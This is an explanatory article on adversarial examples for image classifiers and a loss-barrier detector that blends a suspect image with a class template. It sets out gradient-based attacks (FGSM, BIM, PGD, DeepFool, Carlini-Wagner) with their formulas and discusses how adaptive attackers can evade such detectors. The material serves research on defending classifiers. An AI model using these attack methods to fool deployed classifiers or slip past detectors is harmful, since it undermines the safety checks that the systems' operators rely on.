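# Detecting adversarial examples by the loss barrier, and the adaptive attacks that evade such detectors

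## What are adversarial examples, and what does a detector have to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a revolver so that the network labels it a golf ball, though it still looks like a revolver. Training networks to classify such images correctly has only partly worked, and many researchers have instead tried to detect and reject them. Vrabel and colleagues proposed one such detector, which blends a suspect image step by step into a natural image of the predicted class and checks for a barrier of high loss along the way. Attackers have evaded many earlier detectors that looked reliable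 when published, so evaluating a new one means finding out which attacks it catches and what an attacker who knows about it can do.

### Class probabilities and loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the list has 3,072 entries. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

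Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a stated class y:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

In the example the loss is 0.17 for the likeliest class and 3.17 for the least likely one. The same image has a different loss for every class, so a loss means nothing until one names the class. To turn a loss back into a probability, raise e to the power of minus the loss:

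| Loss | Probability of the stated class |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 1.79 | about 17%, or one in six |
| 5.99 | about 0.25%, or one in 400 |

Every additional 2.3 of loss divides the probability by ten. The values in the table come from two experiments by Vrabel and colleagues, both on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For the first, they chose natural images with losses of about 0.0001 or lower. The second was larger, with 5,000 pairs of each kind that they did not select for such low losses. Its median barrier height was 1.79 between two natural images and 5.99 between a natural and an adversarial one. At a loss of 5.99, the network gives the stated class a probability of about 0.25%. If it spread its probability evenly over all the classes, each would get 0.1%, which is a loss of 6.91.

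### The budget and the attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input natural if somebody created it without hostile intent. An adversarial example x′ is close to a natural input x, but the network misclassifies x′. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to x, measured in a stated norm. The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

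With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in the maximum norm and 128/255 (about 0.5) in the Euclidean norm. Neither norm measures exactly what a person would notice, and the two budgets permit different images. Shifting all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 just fits the maximum-norm budget, but the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Shifting a single value by 0.4 fits the Euclidean budget but is about thirteen times the maximum-norm budget.

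*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose part of a network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the sum shifts by about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and by about 47 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

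An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, and usually works by raising the loss for the true class. A targeted attack must make the network predict a particular wrong class t, and works by lowering the loss for t. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, judge untargeted attacks about an order of magnitude easier because more labels count as success. The mistakes untargeted attacks cause can also be trivial, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

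What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases:

- An oblivious attacker has the classifier but is unaware that a detector stands behind it.
- A black-box attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but lacks its parameters. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on the fact that adversarial examples for one network often fool another.
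- A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the detector completely.

Other authors also use "black-box" for attacks that only query a network's outputs and never compute its gradients. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner regard the oblivious attack as a test any detector should pass trivially, so passing it is weak evidence of security against an adaptive attacker.

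### Five attacks

Work on detection commonly uses five attacks, all of which rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An attack uses this gradient to change the image while the network stays fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes a single step:

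x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the true class, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the network misclassified 87% of the altered images.

One large step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

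x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)))

The Clip function sets any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε, or falls outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, they used α = 1, and their rule gives ten steps for ε = 8.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same kind of procedure from a random point within the budget. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

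xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image to the nearest permitted one. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class instead of adding the gradient of the loss for the true class.

As an example of a single step, suppose three pixels have original values (120, 4, 200) on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attack uses the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, with budget ε = 8 and step size α = 2. After some steps the attack has reached (127, 1, 195), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.03, 0.4). The step uses only the gradient's signs, so it adds (2, −2, 2) and gives (129, −1, 197). Projection lowers the first value to 128, the most the budget allows. The second value is within the budget, but pixels can't be negative, so it becomes 0. The third is unchanged, and the new image is (128, 0, 197). If the budget were 8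 in the Euclidean norm, projection would instead scale the whole change from the original, (9, −5, −3), from length 10.7 down to 8, giving roughly (6.7, −3.7, −2.2).

PGD is a stronger attack when it takes more steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on natural test images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would raise the classifier's loss much more than PGD does.

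FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The other two attacks search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the case of a straight boundary between two classes. If the sign of w·x + b decides the class, the shortest way to the boundary is

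r = −(w·x + b) · w / ‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4) and w·x + b = 10, this gives r = (−1.2, −1.6), a move of length 2. A network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool approximates them with straight ones around the current image. It estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the predicted class changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to carry the image just across the boundary. DeepFool is untargeted and measures distance in the Euclidean norm. In the original paper's tests, its changes were on average a fifth of the size of FGSM's.

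Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the search as one minimisation over the change δ:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ),  where h(x′) = max(Z_rival(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_t is the logit of the target class, and Z_rival is the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 5 and the rival's is 7, then h is 2, and the optimiser can lower the total by closing the gap. Once the target leads by κ (kappa), h stops falling, and only shrinking the change to the image can lower the total further. At κ = 0 the image is only just misclassified, and raising κ makes the misclassification more confident. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small the prediction never changes, and if it is too large the image changes more than necessary, so the attack finds c by binary search. Substituting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) keeps every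 pixel value between 0 and 1 without clipping. The untargeted form instead compares the true class's logit with the highest other logit.

The attacks differ in how often they succeed. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), DeepFool fooled the image network VGG16 on 82% of the images it had classified correctly, BIM on 84%, PGD on 95% and Carlini-Wagner on all of them.

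As of 2026, the standard test for an ordinary classifier is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. It includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that seeks the decision boundary, and an attack that only queries the classifier. The public benchmark RobustBench reports AutoAttack scores. Detection papers such as *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) still run all five attacks above alongside AutoAttack.

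### The detector's task

Classifying images correctly under attack remains hard even for networks trained to do it. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked a large CIFAR-10 network trained this way, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 71%. A detector has less to do, since it can reject an image without identifying the correct class.

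A detector is a second function g that takes the same image as the classifier and returns a score that is higher for more suspicious images. The system rejects any image x with g(x) > φ, where φ is a threshold its owner chooses, and otherwise returns the classifier's prediction. The detector may be another neural network, a statistical test on the classifier's internal activity, or a measurement of something such as the shape of a loss curve.

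Against a bare classifier, a targeted attacker who stays within the budget has to achieve only f(x′) = t. With a detector in place, two conditions must hold for the same image:

f(x′) = t  and  g(x′) ≤ φ

An attack must fool the classifier and evade the detector within the same perturbation budget, and a change that helps with one may hurt the other. An oblivious attack optimises only for fooling the classifier, so it evades the detector only by chance. Attacks on the classifier and detector together optimise for both.

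### Measuring detection

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives five natural images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and four adversarial images scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
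|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one adversarial and one natural image, and the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score natural images higher than adversarial ones.

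An AUC covers every threshold, including impractical ones. Bryniarski and colleagues note that many earlier papers fix the false positive rate at 5%, and they treat 50%, at which the system would reject half of its legitimate inputs, as an extreme upper bound. Even at 5%, a service that handles a million ordinary photographs a day would reject 50,000 of them. The AUC also leaves out the classifier's own errors, so *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) adds an end-to-end accuracy, which counts a natural image as a success only if the detector passes it and the classifier labels it correctly.

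A detector's AUC applies only to the attack that produced the adversarial images it was tested on. Bryniarski and colleagues ran plain FGSM against the Honeypot defence, which plants patterns in a network during training so that attacks drift towards them and become detectable. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 6%, but the detector told the altered images from natural ones with an AUC of 0.994. FGSM fooled the classifier but was not designed to evade the detector, so this AUC doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attack optimised to do both.

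## How does the loss barrier differ between natural and adversarial images, and why?

The idea of a loss barrier comes from research on how networks train. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its loss on the training data is low, and two runs that start from different random values end at different parameter settings. Two papers from 2018, one by Garipov and colleagues and one by Draxler and colleagues, described simple low-loss paths between these settings, which researchers had traditionally pictured as the bottoms of separate valleys with high loss in between. The network works at every point along such a path. Researchers call each low-loss setting a mode, and the existence of the paths mode connectivity. Vrabel and colleagues trace their work to these two papers.

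Such a path is occasionally a straight line, but more often a gentle curve or a few straight segments. Symmetry partly explains these paths. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the function the network computes, so every good setting has many equivalents elsewhere. Vrabel and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete and suspect that low-loss paths are a general feature of very high-dimensional spaces.

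The experiments swapped the roles of parameters and data by keeping one trained network fixed and varying the image. A mode here is an image with a very low loss for a chosen class, such as a photograph that the network labels "golf ball" with near certainty. An adversarial example or a noise pattern optimised for the class can also be a mode. Input space mode connectivity means that one mode can gradually change into another while the loss for the class stays low.

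### Height and gap

The simplest way to turn image a into image c is to blend them. The straight path between them consists of the images

x(α) = (1 − α) · a + α · c,  with α running from 0 to 1

At α = 0.5 every pixel value is the average of the two originals, and the result looks like a double exposure. The loss curve is the loss for one class, computed at evenly spaced values of α. When the curve is used to check a suspect image, image a is the template and the loss is computed for the class the network predicts for the suspect.

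The barrier height is the highest loss on the curve. The barrier gap is the height minus the larger of the two endpoint losses. If the endpoints have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 and the curve peaks at 1.9, the height is 1.9 and the gap is 1.7. If the second endpoint had a loss of 1.5 and the peak stayed at 1.9, the gap would be only 0.4, because the endpoint's own loss would account for most of the height.

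### Why a linear classifier has no barrier

In a linear softmax classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. The loss for class y is

L(x, y) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x) − z_y(x))

where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Along a straight path, each difference zₖ − z_y changes at a constant rate. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of such quantities is convex, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Therefore

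L(x(α), y) ≤ (1 − α) · L(a, y) + α · L(c, y)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two endpoint losses, so it can't exceed the larger one. The highest loss on the path is therefore always at an endpoint, and the barrier gap is zero.

With two classes, for example, the loss depends only on how much the correct logit exceeds the other. If this difference is 6 at one end and 4 at the other, it is 5 halfway. The loss is then 0.002 at the first end, 0.018 at the second, and 0.007 halfway, which lies between the losses at the two ends.

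Linear classifiers have adversarial examples, since the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues does not depend on curvature. An image can therefore be adversarial without any loss barrier on the path to a natural image. Where a barrier exists, it comes from the network's nonlinearity.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a network divides the space of images into regions and computes its logits linearly within each one. The convexity argument therefore holds inside every region, so the loss curve is a chain of convex pieces, and a peak between the endpoints must lie where the path crosses from one region into the next.

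### Going around a barrier

A high barrier on the straight path doesn't rule out a low-loss path elsewhere. Vrabel and colleagues searched for one with a procedure that they adapted from work on parameter space:

1. Compute the loss at 1,000 points on the straight path between images A and C, and find the blend B with the highest loss.
2. Lower the loss of B by gradient descent, allowing only changes orthogonal to the line from A to C. Call the result B′.
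3. Replace the original path with two straight segments, from A to B′ and from B′ to C.
4. If a segment still has a barrier above a chosen threshold, repeat the procedure on that segment.

The restriction in the second step keeps the optimiser from lowering the loss by moving B back towards A or C, which would leave the barrier in place. The optimisation also penalises the mean squared difference between B and B′ and differences between neighbouring pixels.

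They first ran this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with pairs of natural images of the same class. After one round of 1,024 gradient steps, the loss along the new path stayed below their threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. The high-loss blend B and the low-loss image B′ look almost identical. The largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the largest pixel value in the image. Vrabel and colleagues note that the search for B′ resembles the way gradient descent finds adversarial examples.

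Examples from a vision transformer and several smaller networks gave similar results, with the peak loss at least ten times lower on the new path than on the straight one. More heavily regularised transformers were an exception, because even their best validation images had losses of about 0.05, too high to count as modes under the 0.001 threshold. Connecting such images typically took three or more segments.

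Finding a low-loss path was harder in the adversarial case. Vrabel and colleagues used a natural golf ball as endpoint A and the revolver they had altered so that GoogLeNet labels it a golf ball as the other endpoint. One round removed the main barrier, but both new segments had secondary barriers well above the threshold. Further rounds on each segment removed those too. A low-loss path therefore exists between the two images, but it has more bends than the path between two natural golf balls.

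### How large the difference is

To test whether this pattern holds beyond the single revolver example, Vrabel and colleagues compared straight paths for two sets of 5,000 image pairs, again with GoogLeNet. For the natural set, they drew seven pairs of validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and discarded the two pairs whose images differed most in loss. They computed the loss at 250 steps along each remaining path. For the adversarial set, they paired an image of each class with an image from another, randomly chosen class. They altered the second image over 512 gradient steps to lower its loss for the first image's class, and filtered the pairs in the same way.

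| | Natural–natural pairs | Natural–adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier height, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Barrier height, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Barrier gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Barrier gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

In relative terms, the gap separates the two sets more sharply than the height does. The class's probability at the peak is about 60% of its value at the worse endpoint when the gap is 0.47, and 0.5% when the gap is 5.30.

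The mean height minus the mean gap is the average loss of the worse endpoint, which is 1.27 for natural pairs and 0.63 for adversarial pairs. More than half of the average height for natural pairs therefore comes from the loss of one of the photographs before any blending. The adversarial figure is lower, presumably because the attack had already reduced the loss of one of the two images.

The mean gap for natural pairs is more than twice the median, so a minority of these pairs have much larger barriers than is typical. A detector that used only a gap threshold would tend to wrongly flag those photographs as adversarial.

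These figures come from one network and one kind of targeted attack. The attack penalized the mean squared change to the image but had no fixed perturbation budget, so the experiment doesn't show how the barrier depends on ε.

Balasubramanian and colleagues had found a similar barrier in 2023, in a different network and with a norm-limited attack. They took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images from different classes and used targeted attacks to alter the first image of each pair towards the class of the second. They then measured the probability that a ResNet-50 gave to the second image's class along the straight path between the altered image and the natural second image. The median probability was high at both ends and fell to nearly zero in between. In individual pairs the fall was often abrupt and irregular. Since a probability of 1% is a loss of 4.6, near-zero probabilities correspond to barriers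 of roughly the size that Vrabel and colleagues measured. They did not test pairs of natural images from the same class, so their results confirm the high barrier for adversarial images but not the low barrier for natural ones.

### Why adversarial images have higher barriers

Part of the answer may lie in the arithmetic of blending. Let k be the original image and δ the perturbation. Blending the adversarial image k + δ with a natural image a of the target class gives

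(1 − α) · a + α · (k + δ) = [(1 − α) · a + α · k] + α · δ

Halfway along the path from the altered revolver to the golf ball, the image contains a half-strength revolver, a half-strength perturbation and a half-strength golf ball. In a linear classifier, the effects of the revolver and the perturbation shrink in the same proportion, so the perturbation keeps outweighing the revolver. In a nonlinear network, the perturbation may lose its effect sooner than the revolver does. The loss for "golf ball" would then rise until the real golf ball outweighs the revolver. A blend of two golf balls contains no revolver, so its loss would not rise for this reason. This account is consistent with both experiments, but neither team measured the effect of the perturbation separately from that of the image it was added to.

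Vrabel and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that an adversarial image lies near the edge of the low-loss region for its predicted class because it began as an image of another class. The altered revolver image needed additional rounds, which fits this idea but does not measure the image's distance from an edge.

Newer measurements show that closeness to an edge can't be the whole explanation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest point where the predicted class changes, then for the nearest such point in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. When they sampled directions in between, the boundary was usually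 not much farther away. Natural images therefore also lie close to a boundary in many directions. However, these boundaries mark a change of label, whereas the region Vrabel and colleagues have in mind requires a very low loss, so the two edges need not coincide.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how much the boundaries curve, which bears more directly on straight paths. A straight line between two points in a class region stays inside if the region's boundaries are all flat and never bulge inward, but a curved boundary can make the line leave the region and re-enter it. They found more curvature, on average, at boundary points between a test image and its adversarial version than at points between two test images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, flattened the boundaries. Paiton and colleagues did not compute the loss along paths to a template, so the link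 between this curvature and the barrier is an inference.

Vrabel and colleagues speculate that the barriers between natural images are low because of implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to arrive at simple functions even when the objective has no term that rewards simplicity. One form of simplicity is that predictions change little between similar inputs. They point to a theory of very wide networks in which a prediction is approximately an average of the training labels, weighted towards those of images that resemble the input. A blend of two golf balls probably resembles golf balls more than anything else, so the average would favour "golf ball". By the same reasoning, the average for a blend of a golf ball and an altered revolver would also give weight to "revolver".

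Vrabel and colleagues looked for signs of this effect by following a ResNet18 through training on CIFAR-10. At successive stages, they generated five pairs of synthetic low-loss inputs per class and computed the loss along the straight path between the inputs in each pair. The barriers shrank early in training, as expected, but then levelled off, and the variation among them grew. Vrabel and colleagues conclude that several competing effects are probably involved, and they describe the whole explanation as unvalidated. The test inputs were also optimised noise rather than photographs, which further limits how far the results apply to natural images.

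### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues found low-loss paths in an untrained ResNet18, where implicit regularisation can't explain them. They optimised two noise images until both had losses below 0.0005 for the same class. The straight path between the images had a barrier, but two rounds of the bypass procedure produced a four-segment path with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They add in their conference poster that untrained networks often need more rounds than trained ones.

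They conjecture that such paths result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a network with random parameters gives nearly the same output for two inputs chosen independently of those parameters, then a path almost always exists between the inputs along which the output stays within a small tolerance δ. The probability that no such path exists shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

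For simplicity, suppose that the network's output is one number between 0 and 1. Because the network is continuous, a small enough change to the input changes the output only slightly. We can therefore divide the input space into cubes small enough that the output within each cube stays within an interval of width δ. Label each cube with its interval. Two inputs with nearly the same output then lie in cubes with the same label. If a chain of neighbouring cubes with that label connects them, it contains the path.

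Percolation theory, which began as a model of porous materials, describes when such a chain exists. Suppose each cell of a large grid is open with probability p, and liquid can pass only between neighbouring open cells. When p is small, the open cells form isolated pockets. Above a critical value of p, one cluster runs through the grid. The critical value is about 0.59 for a two-dimensional square grid, and it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because each cell has more neighbours through which a chain can continue.

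Let P be the probability that a cell belongs to the enormous cluster, and d the number of dimensions. In high dimensions one can neglect chains that loop back on themselves, and a cell then stays outside the cluster only if none of its neighbours links it to the cluster. Vrabel and colleagues write this as

1 − P = (1 − pP)ᵈ ≈ exp(−pdP)

When pd is large, P is close to 1, and the share of cubes outside the cluster is about exp(−pd). A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so if a cube has a given label with probability 0.01, pd is about 31 and fewer than one cube in ten trillion lies outside the cluster.

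This calculation treats the labels of neighbouring cubes as independent random draws, which is unrealistic because continuity makes their outputs similar. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a conjecture with a proof sketch. They expect the similarity to make cubes easier to connect, since neighbours would tend to share a label, but they have not proved this.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't cover adversarial examples. It concerns untrained networks and inputs that don't depend on the parameters, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial example from the parameters. The noise images in the ResNet18 experiment also depend on the parameters, because gradient descent fitted them to the network. The conjecture also doesn't specify whether the path is straight, so it can't explain the difference in barrier height.

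### Recent work on decision regions

*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) builds on a 2018 result by Fawzi and colleagues, who could often connect two images with the same predicted label by a nearly straight path on which the label never changes. Such a path shows that the two images belong to the same connected piece of a class's region, but the piece could still have holes. To test for holes, Swaminathan and Akgün connected four images of a class into a loop and tried to span the loop with a surface of images that all have the same label.

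Their algorithm begins with a plain blend of the four images and checks the label at a grid of points. If a patch of the surface fails the check, the algorithm divides it into four smaller patches and moves any wrongly labelled corner back into the region with a step similar to DeepFool's. It stops dividing a patch when every grid point has the right label, or when the corners have the right label and differ from one another by at most half a grey level per pixel on average. The algorithm filled all 6,000 loops they tried, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. They also tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. As it should, it failed to fill a loop around the hole, except when the hole was smaller than the algorithm's resolution.

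The first plain blend passed without subdivision for only 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier. Simple blends of natural images thus often leave their class's region, even though other routes stay inside it. This agrees with the small but real barriers between natural images. The comparison is limited because Swaminathan and Akgün tested labels, and a label can stay the same while the loss rises. For example, with 1,000 classes, the predicted class may have a probability of only 10%, which is a loss of 2.3.

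They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so any path between natural images would trivially keep the same label. To get more than one region, they subtracted each class's average score before taking the label. The algorithm then filled 877 of 1,520 loops in the untrained networks, compared with all 2,000 in the trained ones. This suggests that high dimension alone does not produce the regularity found in trained networks, although a failure means only that the search reached its limit, and the adjustment itself changes the regions.

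Another 2026 study concerns the size of the regions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images to which a network gives a particular class with a probability above 90%, or a loss below 0.105. They drew random noise images, raised the probability of the class by gradient ascent until each image entered the set, and measured in how many directions the resulting images vary. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

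(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. Equal variance in three directions gives a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it was above 130,000 out of 150,528.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class's high-confidence region fills so much of the space that any image lies close to it, which would explain why small perturbations are enough for an attack. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions that lay farther from random images. A region that extends in nearly every direction also leaves room for paths around a barrier. But a high participation ratio doesn't prove that these paths exist, because many separate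 clusters scattered through the space would also produce one. Some of the measured variation may also come from the noise images, which had to move very little to enter the regions of the least robust networks.

Adversarial examples also have paths to one another. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, ran PGD twice on the same photograph from different random starting points, which gave two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. They connected these with the curve

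B(t) = (1 − t)² · δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · δ_c + t² · δ₂

and optimised the control point δ_c to keep the loss for the true class high along the whole curve. On ImageNet, the classifier misclassified the photograph at every point they sampled. The curve was hardly necessary in this case, since straight paths achieved 100% under the maximum and Euclidean norms and 97.6% under a third norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

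Straight paths did much worse when δ₁ and δ₂ came from different photographs and a point on the path counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier on both. Only about 12% to 37% of the points on a straight path did so, compared with nearly 99% or more on the optimised curves. Neither δ₁ nor δ₂ was required to fool the classifier on the other's photograph, so the low figure isn't evidence of a barrier between two perturbations that both work. Under the maximum and Euclidean norms, each photograph on its own remained misclassified along roughly two thirds of the path, so a perturbation often kept working after losing much of its strength.

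The result from Kim and colleagues, together with the findings of Paiton and colleagues, counts against the older view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. It is still compatible with the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured, because Kim and colleagues accept any wrong label, while a loss curve follows one class. Their single-photograph paths also connect two altered versions of the same photograph, which can differ by at most twice the perturbation budget, whereas a loss curve runs to a different photograph.

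### Why the path has to be straight

Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path between every pair of modes they tested, including pairs with an adversarial image. If such paths nearly always exist, a detector can't use their existence to separate natural inputs from adversarial ones. Searching for the best path would also remove the difference that a detector relies on, because the search would end at low loss for both kinds of input. The number of search rounds might still provide some information, but each round takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, and the number of rounds depends on the optimiser's settings and the chosen threshold.

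The straight path requires no search because its two endpoints determine it completely, and computing its loss curve requires only running the classifier on the blends. This makes it the practical basis for a detector. However, the detector then measures loss along only one line through a space of thousands of dimensions. The attacker chooses one end of that line, and the loss along it need not be high. Using a procedure called Level Set Traversal, Balasubramanian and colleagues produced misclassified images that have a straight, high-confidence path to a natural image of the predicted class.

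## How does the loss-barrier detector work, and which attacks does it catch?

The simplest detector based on the straight path would reject an image whenever its barrier exceeds a fixed height. Vrabel and colleagues instead give the whole loss curve to a small classifier trained to distinguish the curves of natural images from those of adversarial ones. The curve contains information that the height omits, such as where the loss peaks and how steeply it falls towards the suspect image.

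### The algorithm

The owner of the detector first chooses a template for each class. The detector then processes a suspect image x in five steps:

1. Run the network on x to get its logits and the predicted class y.
2. Take the template for class y.
3. Blend the template with x in evenly spaced proportions and compute the loss for class y at each blend. These values form the loss curve.
4. Sort the logits of x from highest to lowest and append them to the curve.
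5. Compare the resulting vector with stored vectors from images known to be natural or adversarial.

The last step uses k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k stored vectors closest to the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels. The owner creates the stored vectors by running the first four steps on a training set of natural and attacked images.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a ship so that the network labels it an aeroplane. The detector has no information about the ship, so it uses the aeroplane template. With five points on the path, the loss for "aeroplane" might be 0.0 at the template, then 0.4, 3.1 and 2.2, and 0.1 at the suspect image (these numbers are invented). The network gives "aeroplane" a high probability at both ends of the path but only 4.5% at the midpoint.

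Suppose the store contains a natural aeroplane with the curve (0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and an altered truck, also labelled "aeroplane", with the curve (0.0, 0.6, 2.7, 2.5, 0.2). Ignoring the logits, the suspect's curve is 3.2 from the natural aeroplane's and 0.55 from the truck's. The detector rejects the suspect if most of the k nearest vectors come from attacked images like the truck.

Sorting the logits makes vectors from different classes comparable, because the first entry is always the predicted class's score and the second is the runner-up's. Vrabel and colleagues report that the logits help slightly against the simpler attacks. The detector works without them against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

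The detector needs labelled examples of attacks and one template per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100. It also has to run the network once per blend. With the 250 blends used in the ImageNet barrier experiment, checking an image takes about 250 times as much computation as classifying it, although the blends can run in parallel. The detector uses the network's logits but not its gradients or feature maps (the intermediate results inside its layers), so anyone who can obtain logits for chosen images could run it. It also leaves the network unchanged.

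### The benchmark and its attack budgets

Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on a benchmark from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021). It uses VGG-16 networks that correctly classify 83.3% of CIFAR-10 and 72.1% of CIFAR-100 test images. Harder and colleagues ran untargeted versions of five attacks on the correctly classified images. They paired each successful adversarial image with its original, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100, and set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing. Half of the images are adversarial, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

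| Attack | Budget | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03, maximum norm | 95.9% | 76.2% |
| BIM | 0.03, maximum norm | 100% | 98.5% |
| PGD | 0.03, maximum norm | 100% | 98.3% |
| DeepFool | none fixed | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | none fixed | 100% | 100% |

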